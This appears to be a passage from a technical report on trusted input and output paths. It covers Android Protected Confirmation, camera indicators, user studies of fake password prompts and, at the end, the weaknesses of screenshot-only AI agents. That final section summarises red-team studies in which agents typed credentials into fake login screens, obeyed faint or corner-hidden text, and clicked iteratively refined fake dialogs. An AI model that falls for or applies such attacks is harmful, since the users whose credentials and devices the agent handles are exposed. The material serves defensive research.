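Google tried to put the protected screen inside the phone with Android Protected Confirmation, introduced with Android 9 in 2018. It uses a trusted execution environment, an area of the phone's processor that runs its own small programs in memory Android cannot reach. According to Google's *Protected Confirmation*, a remote party can have high confidence in the user's approval even if an attacker has compromised the kernel.

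1. The app creates a signing key in the protected hardware. The key can sign only messages that a user has confirmed, and a certificate says so. The app sends the certificate to the server.
2. Before a payment, the server issues a number for use only once.
3. The app passes this number and a short text, such as "Ashlyn, send $500 to Jordan?", to the protected environment.
4. The protected environment takes over the screen and draws the text itself.
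5. The user approves. On phones that use the power button for this, they press it twice, according to Nok Nok's *Android Protected Confirmation and FIDO*.
6. The protected program issues a token for that exact message, which allows the key to sign it.
7. The server checks the certificate, the signature, the number and the text.

The last check matters because the app may be malicious, and it supplies both the text the user sees and hidden data for the server. Google's *Android Protected Confirmation* warns that the user has confirmed only the text. If a server reads the amount from the hidden data, an app can display "$5" and charge $500. Google's *ConfirmationPrompt* suggests that the server generate the sentence it expects with the same code as the phone, then compare it with the one the user confirmed.

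An app gains nothing by copying the confirmation screen, because the copy cannot produce a signature. The server checks the signature, so the user never has to judge whether the screen is genuine.

#### What a phone maker has to protect

Google's *Protected confirmation implementation* lists the conditions that a phone must meet, and each one closes off a way around the protected screen:

- **The button's wiring.** No component that the kernel controls may be able to put a signal on the button's wire. The power-management chip is one example, because a compromised kernel could use it to "press" the button electrically.
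- **The display.** Every component involved needs trustworthy firmware, especially the driver for the display panel, which could otherwise hide the message.
- **Timing.** The screen must ignore input for at least one second, so that a user who is already pressing the button does not approve a message they have not seen.
- **The text.** If the whole message does not fit on the screen, the phone must cancel the transaction. Otherwise an app could push the important words out of view.
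- **Orientation.** The screen stays in portrait mode, because rotating it could put a button in a misleading place.
- **Other screens.** Notifications may not cover the dialog, and screen-sharing tools may not show it or answer it.

Google acknowledges that a compromised kernel may still block the dialog, but the phone must not issue a token in that case. The feature also does not keep the text secret, so Google tells developers not to display anything they would not ordinarily show on the phone.

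The prompt may also be unavailable while an accessibility service is running. This keeps out apps that operate other apps' buttons, as in Cloak and Dagger, but it may also exclude people who need a screen reader to know what they are approving.

#### Whether it is still supported

The server in this scheme does not have to belong to a bank. At the launch, the Android Developers Blog described work with the US Food and Drug Administration on letting phones control insulin pumps safely, in which a pump could check the signature before changing a dose. It also warned that manufacturers might not be able to offer the feature on every device, because it depends on low-level hardware. In April 2023, Google (2023) announced a pilot in which customers of the Swiss bank UBS would confirm payments on Pixel 6 and 7 phones.

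By January 2024 Google was preparing to withdraw Android Protected Confirmation, which few other manufacturers had adopted, according to Ciudad's *Google baraja retirar una protección de Android para las transacciones* (2024). Google's code change *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation* explains that each manufacturer had to write and maintain a substantial amount of display code for its own protected environment, that no single version would work for all of them, and that few app developers used the feature. Google's sample code illustrates the problem for manufacturers, since it provides neither a secure display nor secure input, and its input module is named "NotSoSecureInput".

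The withdrawal is incomplete. *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, a change in OmniROM's copy of Android's source code, removes the deprecation notices from one part of the system and describes them as an "inadvertent partial deprecation". Google's reference page, last updated in February 2026, does not mark the feature as deprecated. Developers can therefore still call it on phones that have it, but they should not build a service that depends on it. Google suggests replacing it with a key that works only after the user unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN. Google concedes that this substitute is less secure, and it has the same weakness as the security key because nothing ties the fingerprint to the text on the screen.

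### Borrowing the keyboard and screen on an ordinary PC

Ordinary PCs have no protected screen of this kind. In 2012, Zongwei Zhou and colleagues proposed building one from standard parts, with a small hypervisor that temporarily takes a device away from the operating system. They called the result a verifiable trusted path.

1. The hypervisor starts beneath the operating system, and a security chip records exactly which code started.
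2. When a trusted program needs the keyboard or the screen, the hypervisor disconnects that device from the operating system and assigns it to the program, which brings its own driver.
3. The hypervisor blocks every route by which the operating system could still reach the device.
4. The user checks the arrangement with a simple hand-held device, which verifies the computer's signed report of what is running. It stores no secrets, so a thief gains nothing by stealing it.
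5. When the program finishes, the hypervisor returns the device to the operating system.

Earlier systems fell short at the third step. According to *【论文】Building Verifiable Trusted Path on Commodity x86 Computers* (dmx20070206, 2025), they isolated the driver's memory and stopped devices from reading it directly, but left three other routes open. A PC also communicates with its devices through numbered ports, addresses that look like ordinary memory, and interrupts, which are signals a device sends to report an event.

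The operating system normally configures all three for the whole machine. If compromised, it could assign the keyboard's addresses to a second device and intercept what the user types, or send a false interrupt so that the driver registers a keypress that never happened. The hypervisor therefore has to check configuration changes to other devices too while the path is open.

If the trusted side is completely separate, the trusted program cannot use the operating system's services. The hypervisor then has to manage the program's memory and running time, and every device needs a driver small enough to trust. Writing such a driver is feasible for a keyboard or a plain text display, but it would be much harder for a modern graphics card, whose driver is a very large program.

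Before typing a secret, users need to know that the right program will receive it, and they cannot learn this from the computer's own screen. The hand-held device solves this problem, but users have to carry and consult it. Protected Confirmation avoids the problem because the user's answer goes to a server, which can check it.

### Camera lights as one-way output

An indicator light for a camera or microphone is a trusted path that carries only output, since the user has nothing to answer. The usual threat to a trusted path is that malware will fake it, but malware gains little by faking this light, because seeing it on only makes people suspicious. The attacker wants to record while the light is off, so the hardware has to guarantee that the camera or microphone never runs without it.

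The simplest method is to wire a light into the camera's power supply, so that the two can only receive power together. Not every built-in light works this way. If firmware switches the light on, an attacker who can replace the firmware may be able to keep the light off while the camera is on.

Apple has started using protected software to draw the indicator on the screen instead. iMore's *This secret M4 iPad security feature keeps your camera and microphone* reports that the researcher Guilherme Rambo found the first example in the M4 iPad Pro, released in 2024, where the software draws both the camera and microphone dots. The MacBook Neo, a 2026 laptop, has no separate camera light. Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* says that the design prevents untrusted software, even in the kernel, from using the camera without visibly lighting the indicator.

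Apple's page does not explain how. According to Rambo, quoted in Willison (2026), the indicator runs in an exclave, a protected environment separate from the kernel, and goes straight to the display hardware. AppleInsider's *How Apple secures MacBook Neo's camera indicator without a hardware light* adds that exclaves have their own isolated operating system and accept only a narrow range of requests from the kernel. The exclave adds the indicator after the ordinary windows, so an overlay cannot cover it.

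Rambo called the result "almost as secure" as a hardware light. In Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026), John Gruber first presumed that a dedicated light was significantly more secure, but withdrew that view after Apple published its note. A hardware engineer commenting on *Apple’s Camera Indicator Lights* (Schneier, 2026) still preferred a light built into the camera, because Apple's version is more complex and so gives attackers more to target. The engineer has a point about a light wired to the power supply, which has no software to attack, but the exclave may well be more secure than a light controlled by firmware.

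Both kinds of indicator show that something is using the camera, but not which program or why, and they don't protect a user who is looking away.

### What each design still trusts

Only Protected Confirmation and the hypervisor protect both halves of the path on the machine the person is already using. Most manufacturers have not adopted Protected Confirmation, and the hypervisor was a research prototype. The protections people can readily buy either cover only one half or need a second device.

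| Design | Who controls the output | Who receives the input | What must still be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's secure intent | iOS | The Secure Enclave | Apple's two security chips, and iOS for the accuracy of the payment sheet |
| Security key | The computer, apart from a blinking light | The key | The key, and the browser and operating system for what the user is approving |
| Card reader with a screen | The reader | The reader | The reader's firmware, and the user's knowledge of the right payee |
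| Android Protected Confirmation | The protected environment | The protected environment | Its code, the firmware of the display and input parts, and the server's check of the text |
| Verifiable trusted path | The isolated program | The isolated program | The hypervisor, the program and its drivers, the PC's hardware and the hand-held device |
| Light wired to the camera's power | The circuit | No input | The wiring |
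| Indicator drawn by an exclave | The exclave | No input | The exclave's software, the processor and the display hardware |

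## Testing whether people notice a false prompt

Many of the protections described so far work only if the user stops typing when a signal is missing, such as a request for Ctrl+Alt+Del, a coloured frame or a symbol in a reserved strip. A designer can show by argument that no application can copy the signal, but it takes an experiment to find out whether people stop when it is missing.

### Setting up the test

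Someone told to look for fake prompts will look harder than they ever would at work. A useful test therefore needs several things:

1. Participants have another task to finish, because people seldom sit down at a computer to inspect its prompts.
2. They have something to lose, ideally a password of their own.
3. The false prompt arrives without warning.
4. One comparison group sees the false prompt on a system that has no signal, which shows how many people would refuse anyway. Another sees genuine prompts, which shows how often people refuse those too.
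5. The researchers record what people do, and only then ask why.

Real credentials are the hardest part of such a test to arrange, but they affect the result. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to look up account details while the bank's website showed fewer and fewer signs of being genuine. Some participants used their own accounts, and others played a doctor with a test account. In the last task, a full-page browser warning replaced the password page. Of the 22 people using their own accounts, 14 stopped there, compared with 13 of the 35 role players. Telling some role players that the doctor worried about password security made no measurable difference.

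The only deception the researchers allowed themselves was to make participants think they were less safe than they were. A program on the laptop hid the browser's signs of encryption but kept its own encrypted connection to the bank.

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2012), in *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity*, also wanted to know whether people typed real passwords, but could not ethically collect the passwords or test them on participants' computers. Their web page encrypted what each participant typed and left it in the participant's browser, while the researchers kept the key and received only the number of characters. Afterwards, they asked whether the password was real. If the participant said no, they asked for permission to upload it, which gave anyone who had lied a good reason to admit that the password was real.

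### A password box inside a web page

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues recruited 504 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them a dollar each to review three online games. The researchers secretly ran the third site. In most versions, it displayed a notice that the game needed extra software from Microsoft or Apple, depending on the participant's operating system. A few seconds later, a fake system password dialog appeared inside the page.

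Altogether, 142 people typed something into the password field, and 95 of them (19 per cent of all participants) admitted that it was their real password. Another nine denied it but would not let the researchers see what they had typed. The imitations of UAC's credential prompt were the most effective, with 57 victims among 192 people. The researchers repeated one of these attacks with 199 new participants, and 41 of them (21 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 15 to 26) gave up a real password.

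Mac users gave up their passwords less often, but the researchers had put more work into the Windows imitations, so this is weak evidence about the two systems.

The imitations had obvious faults. The false UAC prompt did not dim the rest of the screen, as the secure desktop does, and its user name field was empty. Some participants knew that UAC on their computers would not ask for a password. Most people did not test whether the dialog was a real system window, but one Mac user pressed the key that spreads out all open windows and saw that it existed only inside the browser. Qubes OS advises its users to make a similar check.

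People who didn't type a password had not necessarily detected the attack. The researchers asked 356 of them why they had held back and let them tick several reasons. Of these, 173 said they thought the window was trying to steal their password, 209 feared that the software would harm their computer, and 180 did not know which password to enter. The figure of 173 may overstate how many detected the attack, because some people may have suspected theft only when they saw it on the list.

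In the repeat experiment, nearly half of the participants neither gave a real password nor reported suspecting theft. An attacker with a more convincing reason than a game to ask for a password might have deceived some of them. No group in the experiment saw a genuine dialog, so the results cannot show how many people would have refused a genuine one too.

### When a familiar signal disappears

A well-made fake password box gives the user almost nothing to check. Some banks tried to give customers something to check by asking them to choose a picture, which the site then displayed at every login. Customers were supposed to stop logging in if they did not see the picture.

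To test this, Schechter and colleagues first removed the browser's signs of an encrypted connection, and all 63 people whose responses they could verify logged in anyway. Next, they replaced the picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature. Of the 25 people using their own accounts, 23 typed their passwords.

Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, argued that the experiment exaggerated how often people ignore such signals. Participants in a university classroom want to be helpful and finish their task, which here meant logging in. People who worried most about their bank details may also have declined to take part. Patrick suggested testing one login per person and asking participants to draw up an investment plan, so that logging in to their bank would be only a step in the task.

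In a comment below the post, a reader who had reviewed the paper and worked with one of its authors replied that only three people had refused to take part over privacy. Patrick had also complained that the researchers never checked whether participants understood the risk, and the reader answered that people's failure to understand it was the point of the study. Another reader thought a picture that costs almost nothing might be worth using even if it stopped only 8 per cent of thefts.

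Patrick's objection seems to have been partly right. Lee and Bauer, in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, ran a larger test online with 482 people. When the picture and its caption disappeared, 73 per cent still entered their password, well below the 92 per cent in the classroom, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. Changing the picture's appearance made little difference.

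Phones gave better results. Marforio, Masti and colleagues (2015), in *Personalized Security Indicators to Detect Application Phishing Attacks in Mobile Platforms*, had 221 people use an app for an invented bank over a week. Three groups chose a picture for the login screen and read that they should not log in without it. A fourth group had no picture. On the last day, a false login screen appeared:

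| What the false screen showed | People who withheld their credentials |
|---|---|
| An exact copy, for the group with no picture | 0 of 56 |
| No picture | 30 of 55 |
| A different picture from the user's phone | 23 of 56 |
| A maintenance notice instead of the picture | 29 of 54 |

The group in the first row had nothing to notice, and nobody in it refused to log in, so people in the other groups who refused very probably did so because of the picture. Marforio and colleagues suggest that the picture stands out more on a phone, where the screen has less on it. But their participants had read the instructions only a week earlier, and they used credentials supplied by the researchers, so nobody risked a real account.

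In another Android test published the same year, the operating system drew the signal, showing a lock, the developer's name and a picture the user had chosen in the navigation bar at the bottom of the screen. Participants opened Facebook four times on a simulated phone in a web browser, and two of those times a false login screen appeared. On ordinary Android, fewer than one in five of the 99 participants correctly judged either false screen. Among the 93 who had the signal but no warning about attacks, 65 per cent recognised the false screen that lacked the lock, and 76 per cent recognised a full-screen imitation with the wrong picture.

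The researchers asked after each task whether the app had been the real one, so these figures show how well people can judge when asked. They had stopped counting logins because, in earlier trials, cautious people would not enter their own passwords in an online survey whatever the screen showed, and were careless with invented ones. The test also measured false alarms, which most such tests leave out. About a quarter of the people with the signal misjudged at least one of the two genuine screens, slightly fewer than on ordinary Android.

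### Three reasons for the same mistake

Someone who types a password into a false prompt may not have known the signal, may not have noticed that it was missing, or may have noticed and continued. These cases need different remedies, but the log looks the same for all three.

Researchers can detect ignorance most easily, by asking participants at the end what the signal means. In Marforio and colleagues' study, only 19 per cent of the participants who had pictures had known about such pictures beforehand. Explaining the signal can help, but knowing about it is not enough. Three of Schechter and colleagues' participants mentioned the browser's encryption signs in the final questionnaire, yet all of those whose responses the researchers could verify had logged in when the signs were missing.

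Inattention is harder to measure, because people overestimate how careful they are. In Marforio and colleagues' study, 69 per cent of the participants with pictures said they had checked for the picture at every login, but only half withheld their credentials when it was missing or wrong. A larger or better-placed signal might help.

The third failure is the most awkward for a designer, because the user notices the signal but logs in anyway. When asked about the last login, 54 per cent of those participants said they had noticed something unusual, and 36 per cent of these said they had logged in anyway. Some reasoned that nothing was at stake in a test, and they might have behaved differently with a real account. Others assumed the app had a fault, and one wrote, "I thought it was a temporary bug".

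Users can reasonably assume that a missing signal is only a fault, since pictures fail to load and login pages change without notice. The false maintenance notices exploited this assumption. The remedy depends less on the signal itself than on the genuine system almost never omitting it, and on users having an easy way to continue safely when it does.

### Learning to press a key first

With an attention key, users press a key instead of watching for signs of a false prompt. Libonati, McCune and Reiter (2011) tested this approach in *Usability Testing a Malware-Resistant Input Mechanism* with 85 students, nearly all from outside computing, who logged in to a course website over about four months.

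The system, called Bumpy, protects a password even from malware in the operating system. The user types @@ before the password. An isolated program intercepts what follows, encrypts it for the website and passes only asterisks to the rest of the computer. A separate small display, the trusted monitor, beeps and shows which site will receive the password.

The students used either the original design, one of three variants or an ordinary login. The researchers simulated all of this on the course page, so the "separate" monitor was a small window that users had to open. After 15 days of guidance and four weeks of normal use, the researchers began attacking a random half of the logins without telling users which. The false pages did not respond to the key, showed the wrong destination or already had the @@ typed in. In the final phase, users who had exposed part of their password received an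 explanation.

The table gives the average share of the password that users exposed per login. In the third column, the malware only recorded keystrokes, so users were safe if they remembered the steps.

| Design | Login time | Malware only records | False page, before explanations | False page, after explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| @@, then check the monitor | 9.2 seconds | 4% | 18% | 12% |
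| Double-click the field, then check the monitor | 8.6 seconds | 3% | 41% | 18% |
| A different key sequence for each site, no monitor | 6.3 seconds | 12% | 43% | 29% |
| @@, then copy two digits from the monitor | 11.5 seconds | 6% | 25% | 4% |

An ordinary login took 4.4 seconds and would have exposed the whole password every time. The students therefore learned the habit well, although nothing interrupted them if they forgot it after the first 15 days. A Windows login screen that requires Ctrl+Alt+Del displays a prompt for it each time, so users may learn to wait for the prompt instead of pressing the keys on their own.

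The habit of typing the key sequence was weakest when the sequence already appeared in the box. In that case, users without a monitor exposed 53 per cent of their password on average, compared with 5 or 6 per cent in the two @@ designs with a monitor. This was one of the few statistically significant differences between the designs. Libonati and colleagues think the users with monitors were waiting for a response that never came.

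Copying two digits forced people to look at the monitor but not to read all of it. When the monitor showed the name of another university's website, users of that design still exposed 43 per cent of their password before the explanations and 7 per cent afterwards. Few people faced each kind of attack, so both figures are rough.

Averages also make every design look safer than it is, because an attacker who waits needs only one bad login. Across the first attack phase, the average user's worst login exposed between 43 and 71 per cent of the password, depending on the design.

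### What the results favour

The evidence favours a trusted path that the user opens with an action and the system confirms with a visible signal. With the action alone, a fake page can pretend the user has already performed it, and the signal alone depends on the user's attention. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suggest combining the two, so that the user presses an attention key and then expects to see a private picture. A user who doubts the prompt can press the key again and check for the picture.

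A system also undermines the habit if it asks for the same password elsewhere. Windows lets ordinary applications request a user's login password in a normal window, so people get used to typing it into windows they cannot check. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues conclude that operating systems should forbid such requests.

Even the best of these designs failed to protect some passwords, which is a strong argument for ensuring that a false prompt can collect nothing useful. None of these experiments tested that approach, but it does not depend on users being vigilant. For example, a click on a false UAC consent prompt gives malware no rights, and a security key's signature for a false website does not work on the real one. Where a password is still needed, a signal the user must watch for is better treated as an extra protection than as the main one.

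### From an experiment to daily use

The percentages are not reliable forecasts, because some features of these tests make people look more careless than they are. Participants may trust the university, be using invented accounts or want to finish a paid task. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues mention campaigns of fake antivirus warnings in which about 5 per cent of the computers that displayed the false scan later reported an installation. That is well below the rates in their own study, although the study measured whether people typed a password, not whether they installed a program.

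Other features of these tests make people look more careful than they would be in everyday use. The students in Libonati and colleagues' study knew that simulated attacks were coming, could win up to $150 by protecting their passwords, and faced an attack at about every second login. When they spotted one, they only had to reload the page. A real user may see thousands of genuine prompts before a false one and has no easy way to get rid of malware.

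Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than the percentages themselves, since both groups share most of the same distortions. None of the 56 people without a picture refused, while half of those with one did, which is good evidence that the picture helped. It does not mean that half of a bank's customers would notice a false prompt after two years.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues argue that no laboratory or short field study can prove that a trusted path resists attack, because it depends on habits that people form through repetition over time. Researchers would have to test people who already rely on the trusted path.

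These experiments date from 2007 to about 2015, before fingerprint and face recognition replaced many typed passwords. Some newer research is about which indicators people prefer. In *Improving Mobile Security with Visual Trust Indicators for Smishing Detection*, Zare, Faklaris and colleagues showed 30 people possible warning signs for fraudulent text messages and found that they preferred familiar, colour-coded icons. That helps in choosing an icon to test, but most of the banks' customers still logged in without the pictures they had chosen themselves.

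## What an agent that sees only screenshots cannot verify

People often don't notice when a security signal is missing, but they can check things outside the screen image, such as a light beside the camera or a physical key they can press. A screenshot-only AI agent perceives a computer as images of its screen and acts through synthetic input, so it has to judge every prompt by appearance, like someone at a shared terminal with no secure attention key.

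### The agent's loop

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, describe such agents as working in a continuous cycle of perception, thought and action. In practice it has four steps, and at each one a person has a cue that the agent lacks:

1. A program captures an image of the screen. A person in front of the same screen could also see whether a security key was blinking, and would watch the display change as Windows switched to the secure desktop. The agent gets a still image between actions, and any program that fills the screen can draw a dimmed desktop with a prompt on it.
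2. The program sends the image to a model, along with the user's task and a record of earlier steps. Someone who has just pressed Ctrl+Alt+Del remembers doing so and knows that the next screen is the system's response. The agent's record can show that it requested a keystroke, but not which program received it.
3. The model returns an action from a fixed list. In Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, the list included clicking at given coordinates and typing text. One set of instructions, in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026), tells the model to work out the coordinates from a screenshot before it moves the pointer. A person with doubts can do things that are on no such list, such as reading the payment details on a separate card reader.
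4. The program injects the click or keystroke. A person can press a button that software cannot press, like the one wired to Apple's Secure Enclave. All of an agent's keystrokes come from software, and Windows does not accept Ctrl+Alt+Del from ordinary programs. The agent finds out what its action did from the next screenshot, so a program that controls the screen can fake the result as well.

According to *MirrorGuard*, the model receives the whole desktop as one visual input, and the agent has no way to verify where any part of it came from. A fake system dialog on a web page therefore arrives in the same form as a real one.

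### Why a border or a secret picture is only more pixels

Qubes OS users can trust a window's coloured frame because programs cannot draw there. A screenshot doesn't record which code drew which pixels, so an agent that sees only the screenshot cannot verify whether the system or a program drew what looks like a frame.

Their position can still be evidence. If the compositor reserves a strip of the screen that no program can cover, as Trusted Solaris did, an agent that knows the rule can read the owner's name there and ignore it anywhere else. It might even check more consistently than people do. But the label helps only under certain conditions:

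- The screenshot must cover the whole screen. If the tool captures a single window, the program in that window can draw a false strip along the bottom.
- No program may fill the screen without the compositor's permission.
- The image must reach the model unaltered and sharp enough to read. Qubes OS draws a frame only two pixels wide around menus, and shrinking the image could erase it.
- The agent's instructions must specify where the label is and what to do if it is missing or wrong.

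An agent can also try dragging a suspicious box out of the window it appears in, a test that Qubes OS suggests to human users. This test fails once a program controls the full screen, because the program can then draw the box moving.

A secret picture works only while imitators do not know it, and any program that can capture a genuine prompt can copy the picture. An agent makes copying easier if it saves its screenshots in storage shared with other apps. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, found that four of the five Android agents they tested did this with every screenshot. Malware with access to that storage could also change the image before the model received it.

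### A false login screen on Android

The five agents were AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. All are open-source programs that run on a PC and control a phone through Android's debugging connection. The researchers used a Google Pixel 4 with Android 14 and a Motorola Moto G100 with Android 15, installed a malicious app, and ran each attack 20 times per agent.

For the false login, the agent's task was to log in to WeChat, a messaging and payment app. The malicious app detected WeChat opening and covered it with a copy of its login screen within 50 milliseconds. All five agents entered credentials into the copy in every trial, even MobA, which also received a structured description of what was on the screen. The copy is designed to then disappear and reveal the real WeChat, so that the user notices nothing.

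| What the malicious app did | Access it needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Showed a false login screen | Accessibility service | All five agents entered credentials, 20 times out of 20 |
| Laid faint text over the screen | Overlay permission | Six models read it in 18 to 20 of 20 trials |
| Put text in the screen's rounded corners | Overlay permission | All five agents read it |
| Altered the saved screenshot | Shared storage | Worked on four agents in 19 or 20 of 20 trials |
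| Listened to the channel that carried typed text | None | Worked on three agents, 20 times out of 20 |
| Read typed text through the accessibility service | Accessibility service | Worked on all five agents, 20 times out of 20 |
| Made the agent's PC run a command | Depends on how the text reached the agent | Worked on four agents, 20 times out of 20 |

Developers can fix several of these flaws. MobA, for example, avoided the altered screenshots by sending each image straight to the PC, and Open-AutoGLM avoided the last attack by encoding the text it typed. The false login is harder to fix. Zhang, Xie and colleagues conclude that Android gives third-party agents no trusted indicator to distinguish a genuine system dialog from an attacker's imitation.

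The perfect score needs careful interpretation because the agents' task was to log in, so they had good reason to expect a login screen. The researchers also did not test how people would respond to the same copy. The score covers GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and the small model AutoGLM. The researchers ran only the faint-text test on the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The attack also required a malicious app that already had accessibility access. As the table shows, such an app could read the password while the agent typed it into the real WeChat, so it had little need for a false screen. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents cannot verify a login screen than that thieves would use this method. The researchers say their results show that the attacks are feasible, not how common they would be. They did not test iPhones or phone makers' built-in assistants, and commercial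 agents may have undisclosed defences.

### When the person and the agent see different screens

A user watching the agent work may still miss a false prompt, because a screenshot can contain things that the user cannot see on the phone.

The faint-text test showed six models the words "This is a line of text" at opacities from 2 to 20 per cent. Zhang, Xie and colleagues estimate that people normally don't notice text below about 5 per cent opacity, so the stronger versions might have been visible. At 2 per cent, four of the models read the text every time, one of the others missed it once in 20 trials, and the other missed it twice. The test measured whether the models could read the text, not whether an agent would obey it.

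Rounded corners hide text in a different way. The phone draws a rectangular image, and the screenshot includes the parts that the curved edge of the display cuts off. If the corner has radius *R*, the hidden width at a distance *y* below the top edge is

*w* = *R* − √(*R*² − (*R* − *y*)²).

On the Pixel 4, *R* is 132 pixels, so the hidden strip 12 pixels down is about 77 pixels wide, which is enough for a short command in small type.

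In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden text changes what agents do. In 13 apps, they added a decoy button and misleading messages, such as a notice that a feature was locked until the user pressed the button. For agents that use screenshots, they wrote the messages in a colour only 12 levels away from the background and put the button beside or beneath the front camera. The added content stayed the same whatever the user asked for.

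AppAgent, the only agent in the study that relied on screenshots alone, pressed the decoy in 56 to 84 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of task. The average for all five agents was 67.2 per cent of tasks in the running apps, but this is weak evidence about screenshot-only agents because three of the five read text descriptions instead of screenshots.

None of the 195 people in the study noticed the faint text unprompted. Of the 186 who answered questions about a screenshot, 37 per cent could not see the text even after the researchers told them where to look. Someone supervising the agent would have seen it press part of the screen for no apparent reason.

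### Measurements of false dialogs

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) tested five leading models with a much cruder trick, pop-ups that did not imitate the system. Each contained a summary of the user's request, an instruction to click at certain coordinates and the word "OK". The agents clicked the pop-up in 86 per cent of the steps where one appeared, and their success at the original tasks fell by 47 per cent. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups, or marking the pop-ups as advertisements, cut the clicks by no more than a quarter.

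When the pop-up read "Please click here" instead of giving coordinates, the click rate of a screenshot-only agent fell from 93.3 to 11.3 per cent, because the agent had trouble working out where the pop-up was. Models that locate buttons more accurately lose this partial protection.

Tests in 2026 used more convincing dialogs. Ding and colleagues had a model write a false dialog to suit each of 50 desktop tasks, and ran each task three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the dialog at least once in 94 per cent of the tasks, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 in 44 per cent. Six open-source models ranged from 92 to 100 per cent. These rates are higher than they would be for a single run, but an attacker may also get several chances.

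*MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested false dialogs in 39 phone tasks. The dialogs appeared inside modified apps, such as an ad-free version that a user might install from an unofficial source. An attack succeeded if the agent pressed "Accept".

| How the researchers produced the dialog | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate clicking model | GUI-Owl 1.5, a small model for phones |
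|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted a template from an earlier test | 2.6% | 5.1% | 27.4% |
| Had a language model write it in one attempt | 8.5% | 5.1% | 16.2% |
| Revised it for up to 15 rounds, using the agent's responses | 88.9% | 95.7% | 92.3% |

Laboratories have released stronger models since these tests, so the percentages will soon be outdated. The gap between the first and last rows is more informative, because the same model that rejected nearly all the crude dialogs accepted nearly all the refined ones.

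### Can a capable model spot a fake from context?

The best argument against worrying about false dialogs is that a good enough model will notice something wrong, and models sometimes do. In one of Ding and colleagues' tasks, the user wanted to remove two programs from the Favorites bar on an Ubuntu desktop. A dialog appeared with a message that the system had blocked the change and a request for the agent to click "Authorize". Sonnet clicked it, but Opus called the dialog "a potentially malicious popup" and removed the programs through the ordinary menu.

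Opus had a clue from context, because it is strange for a computer to guard the removal of a favourite. An agent may also notice that a request is unrelated to its task, that the wording is wrong for that system, or that a prompt appeared before anything could have caused it. These clues explain much of the difference between the two Claude models, and better models may well notice more of them.

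But an attacker can remove the clues. In Jin and colleagues' second row, the language model was given the user's task and a screenshot of the page, yet Gemini rejected over 90 per cent of its dialogs. The dialogs succeeded after the software tested them against the agent and rewrote whatever made it refuse. Attackers can run such trials on their own copy of a public agent, but they usually have to guess what a user will ask for. In the 2024 tests, replacing the user's request with a guess based on the screen lowered the click rate of a screenshot-only agent from 93.3 to 53.9 per cent.

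Some screens are easy to predict. A login screen is likely when a payment app opens, and a permission prompt is likely when a camera app opens for the first time. The benchmark in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) automates this prediction by having a model write a permission dialog, with a reason and two buttons, for whichever app is open.

More reasoning does not necessarily help an agent resist a decoy. When Li and colleagues raised the reasoning level of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from minimal to high, its rate of pressing the decoy rose from 43.3 to 79.1 per cent on tasks that the apps supported. They suggest that a model reasoning at greater length may return to the false message repeatedly and treat it as evidence. This agent read text descriptions, so the result may not apply to agents that see only screenshots.

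A perfect copy removes every visual clue. Write *I* for the screenshot and *h* for the history of the task so far. The odds that a prompt is false, given both, are

P(false | *I*, *h*) / P(genuine | *I*, *h*) = [P(*I* | false, *h*) / P(*I* | genuine, *h*)] × [P(false | *h*) / P(genuine | *h*)].

The first factor on the right is the probability that a false prompt would look like this, divided by the probability that a genuine one would. The second is the odds, before the agent looks at the prompt, that a prompt at this point in the task is false. These odds were high for the Favorites dialog because Ubuntu has no reason to ask for authorisation there. If a copy matches the genuine prompt in every pixel, the first factor is 1 and the image adds no information. If the copy also appears when a genuine prompt is due, the agent can rely only on its prior assumption about the risk of attack.

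Training cannot teach an agent to tell a real login screen from an identical copy using screenshots alone. The agent chooses its action from the current screenshot and its history, so if both are the same in the two cases, it will enter the password equally often in each. An agent that always refused would be safe from the copy but could never log in. People who judge by appearance alone have the same problem, which is why Windows NT had them press Ctrl+Alt+Delete to reach the real login screen. To tell the two apart, an agent needs information from outside the screenshot, such as a report from the operating system of which app owns the front window.

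### Genuine prompts that the screenshot omits

Screenshots can also leave out a prompt that is on the screen. Operating systems hide some sensitive screens from capture tools to keep malware from reading them, which hides them from an agent's capture tool too.

On Windows, an agent that sees only screenshots may not see UAC prompts on the secure desktop. Only programs running as the system account can capture that desktop. Many capture tools use the Desktop Duplication interface, which returns an access-lost error when Windows switches desktops. Depending on how the tool handles the error, the model may receive the error itself, a black image or a repeat of the last captured image.

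A screenshot that repeats the previous image is the most misleading kind. Suppose an agent opens an installer and Windows asks the user for consent. The screenshot still shows the ordinary desktop, with no prompt and no installer, so the agent may conclude that its click missed and try again. Its clicks can't reach the prompt either. If an agent keeps repeating an action while its screenshots stay the same, whoever runs it should check the physical screen.

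Android lets apps mark a window as secure, as banking apps often do, to keep the window's contents out of screenshots and recordings. The agent typically receives a black area in place of the window, or no image at all. Ordinary permission dialogs normally appear in screenshots, so the restriction mainly affects payment and password screens. Screen-sharing tools also cannot capture the Android Protected Confirmation dialog.

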